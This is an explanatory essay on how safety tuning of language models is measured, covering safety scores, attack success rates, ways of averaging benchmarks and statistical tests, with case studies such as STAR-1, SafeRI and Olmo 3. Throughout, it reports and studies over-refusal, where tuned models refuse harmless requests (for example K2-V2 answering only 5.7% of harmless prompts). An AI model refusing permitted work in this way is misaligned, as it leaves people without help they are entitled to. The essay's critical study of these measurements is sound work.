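# Measuring safety tuning: what a higher average safety score shows about a language model

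## What a mean safety score is and how safety tuning changes it

Safety tuning is further training meant to make a language model respond safely to harmful requests. Developers usually do it during or after the training that teaches a model to follow instructions. To test whether it worked, they send the model the same harmful requests before and after tuning, and a person or a program decides which responses are safe. The share of safe responses is a safety score. Many teams run several such tests and publish the average, called a mean safety score, next to the model's scores in mathematics, coding or general knowledge. If the average rises and the other scores barely change, the team reports that the model became safer with little loss of ability.

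### How the training works

The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect harmful requests, write or generate a good response to each (usually a refusal), and train the model to make those responses more probable. Training on refusals alone could teach the model to refuse everything, so they mix in harmless requests with ordinary helpful answers. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) gives the quantity that the training minimises as

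$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha \sum_{i} \ell(x_h^i, y_r^i) + (1-\alpha) \sum_{j} \ell(x_b^j, y_a^j)$$

Here $\ell$ is the negative log-likelihood, which decreases as the model gives the desired response a higher probability. The first sum is over harmful requests $x_h$ and their refusals $y_r$, and the second is over benign requests $x_b$ and their answers $y_a$. A larger weight $\alpha$, which lies between 0 and 1, puts more emphasis on safety and may make the model less useful.

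In preference training, developers supply two responses to each prompt, one better than the other, and the training raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) used a common version, direct preference optimization (DPO), on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. DPO measures both probabilities relative to those the model gave before this stage, which keeps the model from drifting far from its starting point.

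In reinforcement learning the model writes its own responses, a scoring program gives each one a reward, and training makes high-reward responses more likely, so the result depends on how the reward is defined. The Qwen team, in *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), first trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, with a reward of 1 when a safety classifier rated its output safe and 0 otherwise. On a test set of 2,000 harmful and 210 benign prompts, the share of safe responses rose from 64.7% to 100.0%. The refusal rate rose from 12.9% to 96.6%. The model's score went from 19.1 to 19.5 on a mathematics test, from 26.4 to 25.8 on a coding test, and from 41.7 to 42.0 on a science test. These figures are for the model with its step-by-step reasoning switched off. Without the refusal rate, the model would have seemed perfectly safe and almost as capable as before.

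The team's second reward was a helpfulness score capped at −10 for unsafe responses and at −5 for refusals. With that reward, the model responded safely 98.1% of the time and refused only 5.3% of the time.

The standard side effect of safety tuning is over-refusal, which means refusing harmless requests. The wording of the training examples may be part of the cause. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) separates refusals into the refusal statement and the explanation that follows it, and finds that the statement contributes significantly to false refusals.

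### From one request to a score

A safety test gives a model prompts such as a request for a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house. A judge, which can be a person, a rule or another model, then decides whether each response is harmful. In the simplest scheme, a refusal scores 1 and a usable guide scores 0. Some judges use a finer scale, such as the one in *Safety Offset Learning* (2026), which runs from 1 for a clear refusal to 5 for explicit harmful assistance. The model's safety score on a test is its mean score over all the prompts, expressed on a scale where higher is safer.

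Researchers who study attacks count from the other end. A jailbreak is a prompt that someone has altered so that a model complies with a request it would otherwise refuse. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful requests for which the judge decides that the attack succeeded. In slightly simplified notation, *HarmBench* (2024), which introduced a widely used test of this kind, defines it as

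$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c\big(f(x_i),\, y\big)$$

where $x_1, \dots, x_N$ are the test prompts, $f(x_i)$ is the model's response to prompt $i$, $y$ is the harmful behaviour the attacker wants, and $c$ is the judge, which returns 1 if the attack succeeded and 0 if it failed. The safety score is the complement, $1 - \mathrm{ASR}$. Researchers also report an ASR for plain harmful requests with no jailbreak at all, so "attack" sometimes means no more than asking.

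The final 7-billion-parameter Instruct model in the Olmo 3 family scored 94.9% on HarmBench's 320 requests, an ASR of 5.1%. On 300 prompts that put similar requests inside a well-known jailbreak, DoAnythingNow, it scored 75.2%, an ASR of 24.8%. Ettinger and colleagues judged both tests with a classifier called WildGuard, but they used its label for whether the output was safe on HarmBench and its label for whether the model refused on DoAnythingNow. A confused, useless reply can be safe without being a refusal, so the jailbreak may not account for the whole difference between the scores. Judges also make errors, and according to *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026), the choice of judge and cutoff can change which model appears more robust.

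### Two ways to average

A test suite is a set of tests that a team reports together, and there are two obvious ways to turn it into one number. Suppose there are $T$ tests, test $t$ has $n_t$ prompts, and the model's safety score on it is $s_t$. The average over all prompts is

$$M_{\text{prompts}} = \frac{\sum_{t=1}^{T} n_t\, s_t}{\sum_{t=1}^{T} n_t}$$

and the average over tests is

$$M_{\text{tests}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} s_t.$$

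The average over prompts and the average over tests are equal when all the tests are the same size, but otherwise they can differ widely. Suppose a model responds safely to 90 of 100 prompts in a small test and to 450 of 900 in a large one. Its average over prompts is 540 out of 1,000, or 54%. Its average over tests is the mean of 90% and 50%, or 70%. If safety tuning fixes the ten remaining failures in the small test and changes nothing in the large one, the average over prompts rises by one percentage point and the average over tests rises by five.

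The same thing happens with real test suites. The table gives the 7B Olmo 3 Instruct model's scores on the six safety tests its developers ran during training, first after supervised fine-tuning and then at the end, after preference training and reinforcement learning. Those later stages trained general abilities as well as safety. The last two rows are calculated from the published scores.

| Test | Prompts | After supervised fine-tuning (%) | Final model (%) |
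|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 320 | 87.7 | 94.9 |
| DoAnythingNow | 300 | 90.0 | 75.2 |
| TrustLLM-JailbreakTrigger | 400 | 84.8 | 79.2 |
| WildGuard-Test | 749 | 98.8 | 99.6 |
| XSTest | 450 | 91.3 | 93.2 |
| WildJailbreak, harmful prompts | 2,000 | 80.9 | 69.1 |
| WildJailbreak, harmless prompts | 250 | 88.1 | 98.0 |
| Average over the six tests | | 89.5 | 87.6 |
| Average over all prompts | 4,469 | 86.8 | 81.4 |

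The later training lowered the model's safety score by 1.9 points when averaged over tests and by 5.4 points when averaged over prompts. Most of the difference comes from WildJailbreak. Its 2,000 harmful prompts make up 45% of all the prompts but only a twelfth of the average over tests, because the developers score WildJailbreak as the mean of its harmful and harmless halves. The model got 11.8 points worse at refusing the harmful prompts and 9.9 points better at answering the harmless ones, so its WildJailbreak score fell by only about one point.

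Other tests support the direction of the change. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports the share of unsafe responses from the same series of models on two further benchmarks. On SORRY-Bench, it was 39.0% before any of this training, 3.0% after supervised fine-tuning and 3.9% at the end. On AILuminate, it was 35.4%, 4.8% and 9.8% at the same points. The full course of training made the model much safer, though the stages after supervised fine-tuning reversed a small part of the improvement.

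The average over prompts weights each test by how many prompts its builders included, so the largest test has the most influence. The average over tests gives a set of 300 prompts the same weight as one of 2,250. Neither is the correct average, and neither has much to do with how often real users send each kind of request. *Gate AI* (2026) reports both, calling them micro and macro averages, and treats a large gap between them as a reason to look at the separate tests, which seems sensible.

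Some teams add another level of averaging. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) averages the test scores within each category, such as safety or instruction-following, and then averages the categories. The Beam team used the result to compare versions of the model and as a "hill-climbing target", a number to raise from one version to the next. When a team uses an average to choose between models, the weights it gives to tests and categories affect which model people get.

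A model that over-refuses can still get a high average safety score when the suite includes harmless prompts. Ettinger and colleagues also tested K2-V2, a 70-billion-parameter model from another developer, LLM360. It refused nearly all the harmful WildJailbreak prompts and answered only 5.7% of the harmless ones, yet it averages 88.5% over the same six tests. The 32B Olmo 3.1 Think model answered 92.3% of those harmless prompts but averages 83.6%.

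### Safety-Tuned LLaMAs: an early version of the claim

In 2023, many open models had been trained to follow instructions using data that contained almost no safety examples. One was Meta's LLaMA, fine-tuned on Alpaca, a public set of general-purpose instructions with machine-written answers. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) read 50 of this model's responses to malicious instructions and found 44 unsafe.

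They then tested how much safety data would fix this. They drew 2,000 questions from an Anthropic dataset in which people had tried to provoke harmful answers. They had OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo rewrite the questions as instructions and write safe responses, most of them refusals. They added 100, 300, 500, 1,000, 1,500 or 2,000 of these examples to 20,000 Alpaca instructions and trained LLaMA 7B, LLaMA 13B and Falcon 7B on each mixture. The results were similar for all three models, and the figures below are for LLaMA 7B.

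The safety tests were small: 100 malicious instructions, 178 instructions to produce hateful text, 40 on controversial topics, 100 harmful questions, and 100 instructions to justify physically dangerous advice. One judge was a model that predicts harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 4, and another was OpenAI's content moderation service. Harmfulness started to fall with only 100 safety examples, and the authors concluded that 500 to 1,000 were enough to reduce it substantially. The paper's summary describes this as "just 3% safety examples". The paper plots mean harmfulness separately for each test, so readers can see which tests account for the gain.

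Adding safety examples barely changed the model's capability. With 0, 500 and 2,000 safety examples, the model scored 77.16, 77.13 and 77.09 on BoolQ (yes-or-no reading questions), 34.8, 34.8 and 34.6 on OpenBookQA (elementary science), and 79.65, 79.54 and 79.33 on PIQA (physical common sense). On AlpacaEval, where another model compares whole responses with those of a reference model, the win rate was 30.17%, 34.17% and 33.00%. All the AlpacaEval results were within two standard deviations of one another, so the apparent rise is probably noise.

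On BoolQ, OpenBookQA and PIQA, a model picks from a few fixed answers, so a habit of refusing is unlikely to show. Bianchi and colleagues tested for that habit separately, using 50 harmless prompts from an early version of XSTest, a benchmark of safe requests that superficially resemble unsafe ones ("Where can I shoot a photo?"). The model with 2,000 safety examples, about 9% of its training data, scored 77.09 on BoolQ but gave over-cautious responses to more than half of these prompts.

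In another of their experiments, which gets less attention than the 3% figure, a model trained on the original questions ("How do I break into a house?") complied with harmful instructions more often than one trained on the same requests rewritten as instructions ("Write a step-by-step guide..."). They did not test jailbreaks, reasoning that direct requests are more common, and said they expected expert attackers to find ways around the safety tuning.

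Researchers still make this kind of claim. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that fine-tuning raised the refusal rate for harmful requests from 9.7% to 96.5% on one test while preserving capability. The claim for STAR-1, a small set of safety examples for reasoning models, is similar.

How much such a claim supports depends on three questions:

- What does the average contain? The choice of tests, their weights and the judge can change the size of a gain, and sometimes its sign: *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) finds that fine-tuning on harmless data can seem to raise or lower safety, depending on the benchmark and the judge.
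- What does the target mean? Some teams describe a gain as progress toward a target score, one that they treat as ideal or sufficient, and the description is only as informative as the reason for choosing that score.
- Does the gain extend beyond the test, to requests and attacks that the developers used neither in training nor in choosing the model?

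## STAR-1: a large safety gain for a small loss of reasoning

STAR-1 is a set of 1,000 safety examples for reasoning models, which are language models that write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *STAR-1*, fine-tuned five such models on it. They report that safety improved by an average of 40.0% over four tests, while reasoning declined by an average of 1.1% over five tests. The safety gain is far too large to be chance. It is harder to establish that the reasoning loss is small, because more than half of the average decline comes from five mathematics problems.

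### The data, the training and the tests

The team began with 529,816 harmful instructions from 18 existing collections and removed near-duplicates, which left 40,961. OpenAI's GPT-4o sorted these into eight categories, such as privacy and self-harm, and the team wrote a policy for each category. They gave each instruction and its policy to the large reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, which applied the policy in a written chain of reasoning and then answered. GPT-4o scored each result from 0 to 10 for safety, for applying only the relevant rules, and for the logic of its reasoning. The team took the 2,368 examples that scored 10 on all three and cut them to 1,000 by removing some from the categories and sources with the most examples.

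The five models were "R1-distilled" versions of Qwen and Llama with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, trained to reason from DeepSeek-R1's output. Wang and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning and went through the 1,000 examples five times, which took 45 minutes on eight GPUs for the 8B model. The reasoning text in the examples mattered most for the smallest model. When the team trained on the answers alone, the 1.5B model reached a safety score of 54.1% instead of 90.3%, and the 8B model 89.5% instead of 94.6%.

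The safety tests were StrongReject (313 prompts), JBB-Behaviors (100), WildChat (370) and WildJailbreak (250), and Meta's Llama Guard classified the responses. The reasoning tests covered academic knowledge (MMLU-Pro), competition mathematics (AIME 2024 and Math500), graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) and programming (HumanEval). The models always chose the most probable next token, so each gave one fixed answer per prompt. Both averages give every test equal weight. The last row is calculated from the published scores.

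| Model | Safety before (%) | Safety after (%) | Change | Reasoning before (%) | Reasoning after (%) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 35.8 | 90.3 | +54.5 | 44.2 | 43.0 | −1.2 |
| Qwen 7B | 45.4 | 93.3 | +47.9 | 60.4 | 57.4 | −3.0 |
| Llama 8B | 55.7 | 94.6 | +38.9 | 56.3 | 55.2 | −1.1 |
| Qwen 14B | 64.5 | 95.6 | +31.1 | 70.2 | 68.8 | −1.4 |
| Qwen 32B | 68.4 | 96.1 | +27.7 | 74.8 | 76.1 | +1.3 |
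| Mean | 54.0 | 94.0 | +40.0 | 61.2 | 60.1 | −1.1 |

Both headline figures are in percentage points. Relative to their starting values, the safety score rose by 74% and the reasoning score fell by 1.8%. The share of unsafe responses fell from 46.0% to 6.0%, a reduction of 87%.

### What the averages hide

The safety gain shrinks steadily as the models get larger, but all five finish between 90% and 96%. The gain therefore depends mostly on how unsafe the model was before tuning. A model that already scores 90% on these tests can gain at most ten points.

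The gain also varies by test. Averaged over the five models, it was 56.0 points on JBB-Behaviors, 47.3 on StrongReject, 35.4 on WildJailbreak and 21.4 on WildChat. WildChat may be the closest of the four to ordinary use, because its prompts come from people's real conversations with ChatGPT. Its gain was about half the average across the four tests, and 11% of responses on it were still unsafe after tuning.

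Reasoning scores fell by three points in the 7B model and rose in the 32B model, a difference the average doesn't show. The results split by test are more informative. They are means over the five models, again calculated from the published scores.

| Reasoning test | Questions | Before (%) | After (%) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 12,102 | 53.7 | 53.9 | +0.2 |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 46.7 | 43.3 | −3.3 |
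| Math500 | 500 | 84.9 | 84.7 | −0.2 |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 47.3 | 46.6 | −0.7 |
| HumanEval | 164 | 73.4 | 71.9 | −1.6 |

AIME has only 30 problems but makes up a fifth of the reasoning average. Together, the five models solved 70 of 150 problems before tuning and 65 after, and that difference of five accounts for about 60% of the average decline. If every question counted equally, MMLU-Pro would make up 93% of the total and the models would seem to have improved by about 0.2 points.

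Scores on individual benchmarks changed much more than the averages did. The 32B model gained 7.4 points on HumanEval and lost 6.6 on AIME, while the 14B model lost 5.5 on HumanEval. It seems unlikely that training on a thousand examples about harmful requests made one model better at programming and another worse. Much of this variation is probably noise, and noise that large could hide a real loss as easily as it could create a false one.

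### Showing that a loss is small

A statistically insignificant drop in score does not show that a model is unharmed, though it is often used to defend a claim of "no large loss". Small tests rarely find a significant drop. Suppose a model loses four of the 30 AIME problems and gains none, so its score falls by 13 points. If each change were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this lopsided would happen 12.5% of the time. That is well above the usual 5% threshold, so the drop would not count as significant.

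A better test reverses the burden of proof. The team decides before looking at the results how large a loss it would accept, and calls this the margin, $m$. It then claims success only if the data rule out a loss as large as $m$. For one test with $n$ questions, the condition is approximately

$$\hat{\Delta} - 1.645\sqrt{\frac{p_d}{n}} > -m$$

where $\hat{\Delta}$ is the observed change in the score and $p_d$ is the share of questions that the model gets right only before tuning or only after it. The left side is the lower end of a 90% confidence interval for the true change. Statisticians call this a non-inferiority test.

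*Closing the Social-Semantic Gap* (2026) has a small example from outside safety. It compared 121 pairs of responses, each with one response to a full prompt and one to a shortened version. An ordinary test found no significant difference in quality (p = 0.21). The researchers had also set a margin of one point, 6.7% of the rating scale, and the data ruled out a loss that large (p = 0.010). The two test statistics together are much more informative than "not significant", because they imply that the shortened prompts did about 0.35 points worse and that the plausible loss extended to about 0.8.

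Such margins are rare in claims about language models. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, audited 16 claims that a compressed model, one stored at lower numerical precision, was equivalent to the original. None stated a numerical margin in advance. Singh also found that many answers can change even when the score barely does. Two compressed versions of one model differed by 0.58 points on 1,000 mathematics questions, but 9.1% of the answers changed from right to wrong from one version to the other, and 8.5% changed from wrong to right.

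This movement determines how long a test has to be. To have an 80% chance of passing when the true change is zero, Singh's formula requires

$$n = \left(\frac{(1.645 + 0.842)\sqrt{p_d}}{m}\right)^2.$$

If a fifth of the answers change, testing for a margin of two points takes about 3,100 questions, and testing for a margin of one point takes about 12,400. MMLU-Pro is the only reasoning test in STAR-1 with more than 500 questions.

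The published scores allow a rough version of this check for STAR-1. If tuning changed the outcome on a fifth of the questions in every test, independently across tests and models, the 90% interval for the average change across the five models runs from a loss of 2.5 points to a gain of 0.3. That would meet a margin of three points but not one of two. A fifth is within the range Singh saw in compressed models, where the middle half of the comparisons ran from 6.4% to 22.5%. Under the same assumption, the interval for the 7B model alone runs from a loss of 6.2 points to a gain of 0.2. The claim of a small loss is therefore fairly well supported for the average, but much less so for most of the individual models.

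### ReSI: a margin checked on 50 prompts

*ReSI* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds a margin for acceptable losses into the training procedure. In each round, the system runs automated attacks on the current model and trains candidate replacements on the attacks that succeeded. It then promotes the candidate with the largest safety gain, considering only those that lose at most three percentage points, relative to the original model, in following instructions and in answering harmless requests.

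Across four models, the mean attack success rate of X-Teaming, an attack that the training did not use, fell from 86.0% to 31.5%. However, the three-point margin is weaker than it looks, because the system applies it to the observed score on only 50 prompts for each ability. Suppose that, out of all harmless prompts, a candidate newly refuses 8% and newly answers 2%. Its true loss is six points, but it would still pass about one time in four. Trying several candidates makes it more likely that a damaged one passes.

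The check also did not cover knowledge and scientific reasoning, where the largest losses occurred. Ministral-3-14B fell from 71.2% to 66.2% on GPQA Diamond and from 73.4% to 70.1% on a 1,000-question sample of MMLU-Pro. The GPQA drop is ten questions out of 198 and could be mostly chance. The MMLU-Pro drop is better evidence, and both rival safety methods the team tried on Ministral also lowered its scores on both tests, so some of the loss is probably real. The other three models improved on GPQA Diamond, so the average over all four rose by 0.1 points and does not show Ministral's loss.

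Zheng and colleagues caution that "single-run comparisons do not establish statistical significance". They also warn that the instruction-following and harmless-request prompts used in the check overlap with the final tests, so good final scores on those two abilities are not independent evidence.

A single run also can't show how much a score varies because of randomness in training, and a confidence interval over questions doesn't capture this variation. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) measured it for safety scores in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on two sets of harmless instructions and repeated each training run five times, changing only the random seed, which determines chance elements such as the order of the examples. They counted how many of the 440 harmful requests in SORRY-Bench each model fulfilled.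 In the most extreme case, the share fulfilled was 73% with one seed and 82% with another.

Part of that spread came from the randomness of the responses. Fraser and colleagues tested single models five times at a temperature of 0.7, which lets a model sometimes choose less probable words. The scores varied from run to run, and they varied more after fine-tuning. The Llama models were also more harmful on average at 0.7 than at 0, while the Mistral models showed no clear difference. Wang and colleagues used a temperature of 0 for STAR-1.

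Fraser and colleagues recommend repeated runs whenever someone claims that one model or method is safer than another. A nine-point swing could reverse the order of two methods a few points apart, but it would not erase STAR-1's gains, the smallest of which is 27.7 points. Their models were small and tuned to follow general instructions. They did not measure reasoning, so we still don't know how much reasoning scores vary between seeds after safety tuning.

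### Abilities outside the tests

Every reasoning test in STAR-1 has an answer that a program can check, so scoring is reliable, but the tests leave out open-ended writing, following detailed instructions, long conversations and the use of tools. They also include no harmless requests on sensitive subjects, and on XSTest two of the tuned models avoided over-refusal only 68.9% of the time.

The experiments of Li, An and colleagues (2026), in *SafeSteer*, show how much this choice can matter. Their method, SafeSteer, starts by making a copy of the model that refuses everything, harmful or harmless, which they do by adding a fixed vector to its internal activations. They then find the 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) that this vector promotes most consistently. Finally they train the original model on 100 harmful prompts to imitate the copy, but only in the probabilities of those 50 tokens.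 The training minimises

$$\sum_{v \in \mathcal{S}} q(v)\,\bigl[\log q(v) - \log r(v)\bigr]$$

at each step of a response, where $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of 50 tokens, $q(v)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to token $v$, and $r(v)$ is the probability that the refusing copy gives to it. Li and colleagues expected that leaving the rest of the vocabulary out of this sum would protect the model's other abilities.

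They compared SafeSteer with five other methods on four models. The table gives some of their results for Llama-3.2-3B. ASR is averaged over seven sets of harmful requests, and AlpacaEval is the only capability test with open-ended responses.

| Test | Before tuning | DPO-Mix | W-DOOR | SafeSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean ASR (%) | 5.26 | 4.42 | 3.50 | 4.06 |
| MMLU | 62.19 | 62.02 | 55.83 | 61.64 |
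| AlpacaEval | 92.80 | 79.75 | 79.32 | 90.80 |
| GSM8K | 72.78 | 74.68 | 3.56 | 72.02 |
| MATH | 37.60 | 37.40 | 0.40 | 36.80 |
| HumanEval | 53.67 | 54.27 | 31.10 | 53.04 |
| Capability average | 63.61 | 61.62 | 34.04 | 62.86 |

(The five capability scores before tuning actually average 63.81, so SafeSteer's loss is nearer 0.9 points than the 0.75 that the published averages imply.)

W-DOOR lowered the ASR by less than two points, while the model's score on GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems, fell from 72.78 to 3.56. Testing only MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, would have shown a loss of about six points. W-DOOR also cut the capability average by at least 14 points on each of the other three models. Li and colleagues ran their competitors' methods themselves, so W-DOOR might do better with other settings. Some of the GSM8K drop could also come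 from a change in how the model formats its answers. Singh found that a different rule for extracting the final answer raised one unmodified model's GSM8K score from 23.2% to 56.6% on the same outputs.

DPO-Mix is the more worrying case for STAR-1 because the damage is easier to miss. The model tuned with DPO-Mix improved by half a point on average on the four tests with checkable answers, but lost 13 points on AlpacaEval. STAR-1's reasoning suite has no test like AlpacaEval, so a similar loss would not have shown up in the 1.1-point figure, though this is not evidence that STAR-1 caused one.

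### Comparing safety at the same capability

A ranking by ASR alone would put W-DOOR ahead of SafeSteer, which few developers would accept. To avoid this, Vishnubhotla and colleagues propose in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* that researchers fix a capability goal before they compare safety. Fine-tuning results depend on settings such as the number of passes through the data and which parts of the model to adjust. If researchers choose these arbitrarily, they can compare an undertrained model with a fully trained one and credit the difference to the safety method. A developer would choose the settings that do best on the intended task, so safety at those settings is what matters in practice.

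Their experiments concern fine-tuning for ordinary tasks, which puts safety at risk, but the argument applies equally when safety is the aim. They trained four Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on five harmless datasets, four of which had checkable answers: school mathematics, school science, advanced science, and yes-or-no questions about a text. They tried four configurations of LoRA, a method that trains small additions to a model and leaves its original weights unchanged, and saved the model after each of five passes through the data. They tested safety with 1,840 harmful prompts from four benchmarks and two judges, one for harmful content and one for compliance.

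SafeLoRA modifies the result of LoRA training to preserve safety. In tests with Llama-8B trained on GSM8K, ordinary LoRA gave an accuracy of 68.5% and a harmful response rate of 6.9%. The most accurate SafeLoRA version more than halved the harmful response rate, to 3.2%, with almost the same accuracy (67.8%). The safest version reduced the rate to 2.5%, but its accuracy was only 49.7%. On the advanced science data, the most accurate SafeLoRA version did worse than ordinary LoRA on both measures. Its accuracy was four points lower, and its harmful response rate was 6.7% rather than 3.6%.

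Choosing each method's most accurate version does not guarantee that the methods end up equally capable, as the science result shows. A stricter rule would set a floor and pick the safest version above it:

$$\max_{\theta}\; S(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(\theta) \ge C_0 - m$$

Here $S$ and $C$ are the safety and capability scores of a version $\theta$, $C_0$ is the original model's capability score, and $m$ is the acceptable loss. ReSI's check has this form, with a separate minimum score for each of two abilities.

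Wang and colleagues compared STAR-1 with SafeChain, an earlier set of 40,000 safety examples. They described the two as comparable in reasoning, with averages of 50.2% and 49.9% over the 1.5B and 7B models, but the gap was wider at each size. At 1.5B, STAR-1 scored 3.0 points higher in reasoning and 19.0 points higher in safety. At 7B, it scored 22.7 points higher in safety but 2.3 points lower in reasoning. STAR-1 is very likely the better dataset for safety, but the 7B results do not show how large its advantage would be if the two models reasoned equally well.

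Vishnubhotla and colleagues found another reason to look at capability and safety together. Models trained to answer with a single letter or word often answered harmful requests the same way. Llama Guard labelled many of these replies unsafe, even though a single letter cannot help anyone do harm. After training on multiple-choice science questions, Qwen-4B had a harmful response rate of 48.7%, compared with 27.0% before training and at most 14.2% after training on the other checkable datasets. SafeLoRA reduced the 48.7% rate to 4.5%. It also made the responses more coherent, so part of the apparent safety gain probably came from giving Llama Guard text it could assess.

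Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend that researchers always report the perplexity of the responses to safety prompts, a measure of how improbable the text is according to another language model. High perplexity is a sign that the responses may be garbled and the safety score unreliable. The score can also be too high, since a model too damaged to write usable instructions will often pass as safe. That may explain some of W-DOOR's low ASR, but it is unlikely to explain STAR-1's safety gain, because STAR-1's models still solve nearly as many mathematics problems as they did before tuning.

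## SafeRI and AIR-BENCH Live: what goes into an average

STAR-1's gains were so large on every safety test that any sensible way of combining the scores would have shown them. When a model has already had safety tuning, further work tends to move a few scores by a few points. Which method looks safest can then depend on which tests are included and how their scores are averaged.

### One weak score among five

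*SafeRI* (Ma, Gu and colleagues, 2026) adds a safety mechanism to vision-language models, which take images as well as text. The models it started from already refused most harmful requests. The method leaves their weights unchanged and adds a small detector that uses the model's internal state at each token to estimate the probability that the response is about to become unsafe. When the estimate passes 0.8, a LoRA add-on steers the next eight tokens toward a safe response. The eight-token window restarts whenever the estimate passes 0.8 again.

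The team compared SafeRI with the same add-on switched on permanently ("Always-on") and with DPO. The table gives the safety scores for Qwen3.5-9B. The geometric and harmonic means, the minimum and the last row are calculated from the published scores.

| Test | Original | SafeRI | Always-on | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPA-VL | 95.47 | 99.25 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| AdvBench | 99.62 | 99.42 | 99.62 | 99.62 |
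| HADES | 94.89 | 98.31 | 100.00 | 99.91 |
| XSTest | 90.50 | 90.50 | 81.33 | 86.89 |
| MSSBench | 52.33 | 56.92 | 66.12 | 57.81 |
| Arithmetic mean | 86.6 | 88.9 | 89.4 | 88.8 |
| Geometric mean | 84.4 | 87.0 | 88.3 | 87.1 |
| Harmonic mean | 81.7 | 84.9 | 87.0 | 85.0 |
| Minimum | 52.3 | 56.9 | 66.1 | 57.8 |
| Arithmetic mean without MSSBench | 95.1 | 96.9 | 95.2 | 96.6 |

SPA-VL pairs harmful questions with images, AdvBench consists of harmful text instructions, and HADES contains image-based jailbreaks. XSTest has 250 harmless prompts and 200 harmful ones. In MSSBench, the picture determines whether a request is safe, and the score is the mean of the model's accuracy in safe situations and its accuracy in unsafe ones.

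SafeRI's arithmetic mean is 88.88, which is 11.12 points short of 100. MSSBench accounts for 77.5% of that shortfall, XSTest for 17.1%, and the other three tests together for 5.4%. So the average mostly reflects how well the model reads a situation from a picture. A reader who sees only 88.88 couldn't know this, and might reasonably suppose that the model gives harmful help about one time in nine.

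Always-on has the highest average, but only because of MSSBench. It gained 13.8 points there and lost 9.2 on XSTest, where over-refusal lowers the score. Without MSSBench, SafeRI leads by 1.6 points. Ma and colleagues argue for SafeRI mainly on capability. The average over three general multimodal tests fell from 67.85 to 67.64 with SafeRI, 60.44 with Always-on and 44.95 with DPO.

The SafeRI paper also reports results for a jailbreak called PAIR on HarmBench but leaves them out of the average. With up to ten attempts per request, PAIR succeeded on 25.31% of requests with the original model and 24.06% with SafeRI. If PAIR had been a sixth test in the average, SafeRI's mean would have been 86.7 and its gain 2.14 points instead of 2.32. The gain barely changes, but a reader who cares about jailbreaks would want to know that PAIR still worked on almost a quarter of the requests.

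### What each kind of mean assumes

For $T$ tests with scores $s_t$, the geometric and harmonic means are

$$G = \left(\prod_{t=1}^{T} s_t\right)^{1/T} \qquad\text{and}\qquad H = \frac{T}{\sum_{t=1}^{T} 1/s_t}.$$

The geometric and harmonic means both fall below the arithmetic mean whenever the scores differ, and the harmonic mean falls further. The means also differ in how much a gain on one test offsets a loss on another. With the arithmetic mean, a point gained on one test offsets a point lost on any other. With the geometric mean, equal percentage changes cancel, so at SafeRI's current scores one point on MSSBench offsets 1.7 points on SPA-VL. With the harmonic mean, it offsets 3.0 points. The minimum allows no offsetting, because it rises only when the weakest score improves.

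The right way to combine the scores depends on who might do harm. If harmful requests arrive in fixed proportions, an arithmetic mean weighted by those proportions gives the share of safe responses. If an attacker can choose among several kinds of request, they will choose the one that works, so the minimum score better reflects the risk. The minimum is fragile, though, because one badly built or very hard test can determine every model's result.

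All of these means use the share of safe responses, so improvements have little effect on them when that share is already close to 100%. SafeRI cut unsafe responses on SPA-VL by more than four-fifths, from 4.53% to 0.75%. This raised the arithmetic mean less than the improvement on MSSBench, where the error rate fell by a tenth.

The geometric and harmonic means also depend on where zero lies. On MSSBench a model can score 50 by refusing every request, or by answering every request, so the original model's 52.33 is barely above no discrimination at all. *CyberDualEval* (2026), a benchmark of risky and legitimate requests about computer security, uses a scale that corrects for this:

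$$\text{refusal quality} = \text{correct compliance rate} + \text{correct refusal rate} - 1$$

A model that refuses everything and a model that answers everything both score 0 on this scale. Converting the MSSBench scores to it gives 4.7% for the original model and 13.8% for SafeRI. With the same responses, the harmonic mean over the five tests then falls from 81.7 to 19.5 for the original model and from 84.9 to 44.0 for SafeRI. A harmonic mean is therefore hard to interpret unless zero has a comparable meaning on every test.

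### SPQR: a harmonic mean in practice

Alam, Saadi and colleagues (2025), in *SPQR*, chose the harmonic mean for a benchmark of safety methods for image generators. Their four scores are safety ($S$), how closely the images match harmless prompts ($P$), image quality ($Q$), and robustness ($R$), meaning how well the safety survives later fine-tuning on harmless data. The overall score is

$$\mathrm{SPQR} = \frac{4}{1/S + 1/P + 1/Q + 1/R}.$$

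Users can give each of the four terms its own weight, but Alam and colleagues left all the weights at 1. They wanted a score in which excellence on one measure could not make up for failure on another.

A method called EraseDiff shows the effect. On Stable Diffusion 1.5 it scored 0.988 for safety, 0.593 for matching prompts, 0.050 for quality and 0.726 for robustness after fine-tuning on general data. The arithmetic mean is 0.589 and the SPQR score is 0.166. A very safe generator of very poor images should not rank highly, so the penalty seems right. RECE, the best method in that setting, scored at least 0.93 on all four and 0.956 overall. (The prose of the paper gives 0.608 for RECE, but the table gives 0.956, which matches the formula.)

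The choice of mean also changes how other methods rank. AdvUnlearn has a higher arithmetic mean than Scissorhands (0.697 vs. 0.646) but a lower SPQR score (0.411 vs. 0.575), because its robustness is only 0.159.

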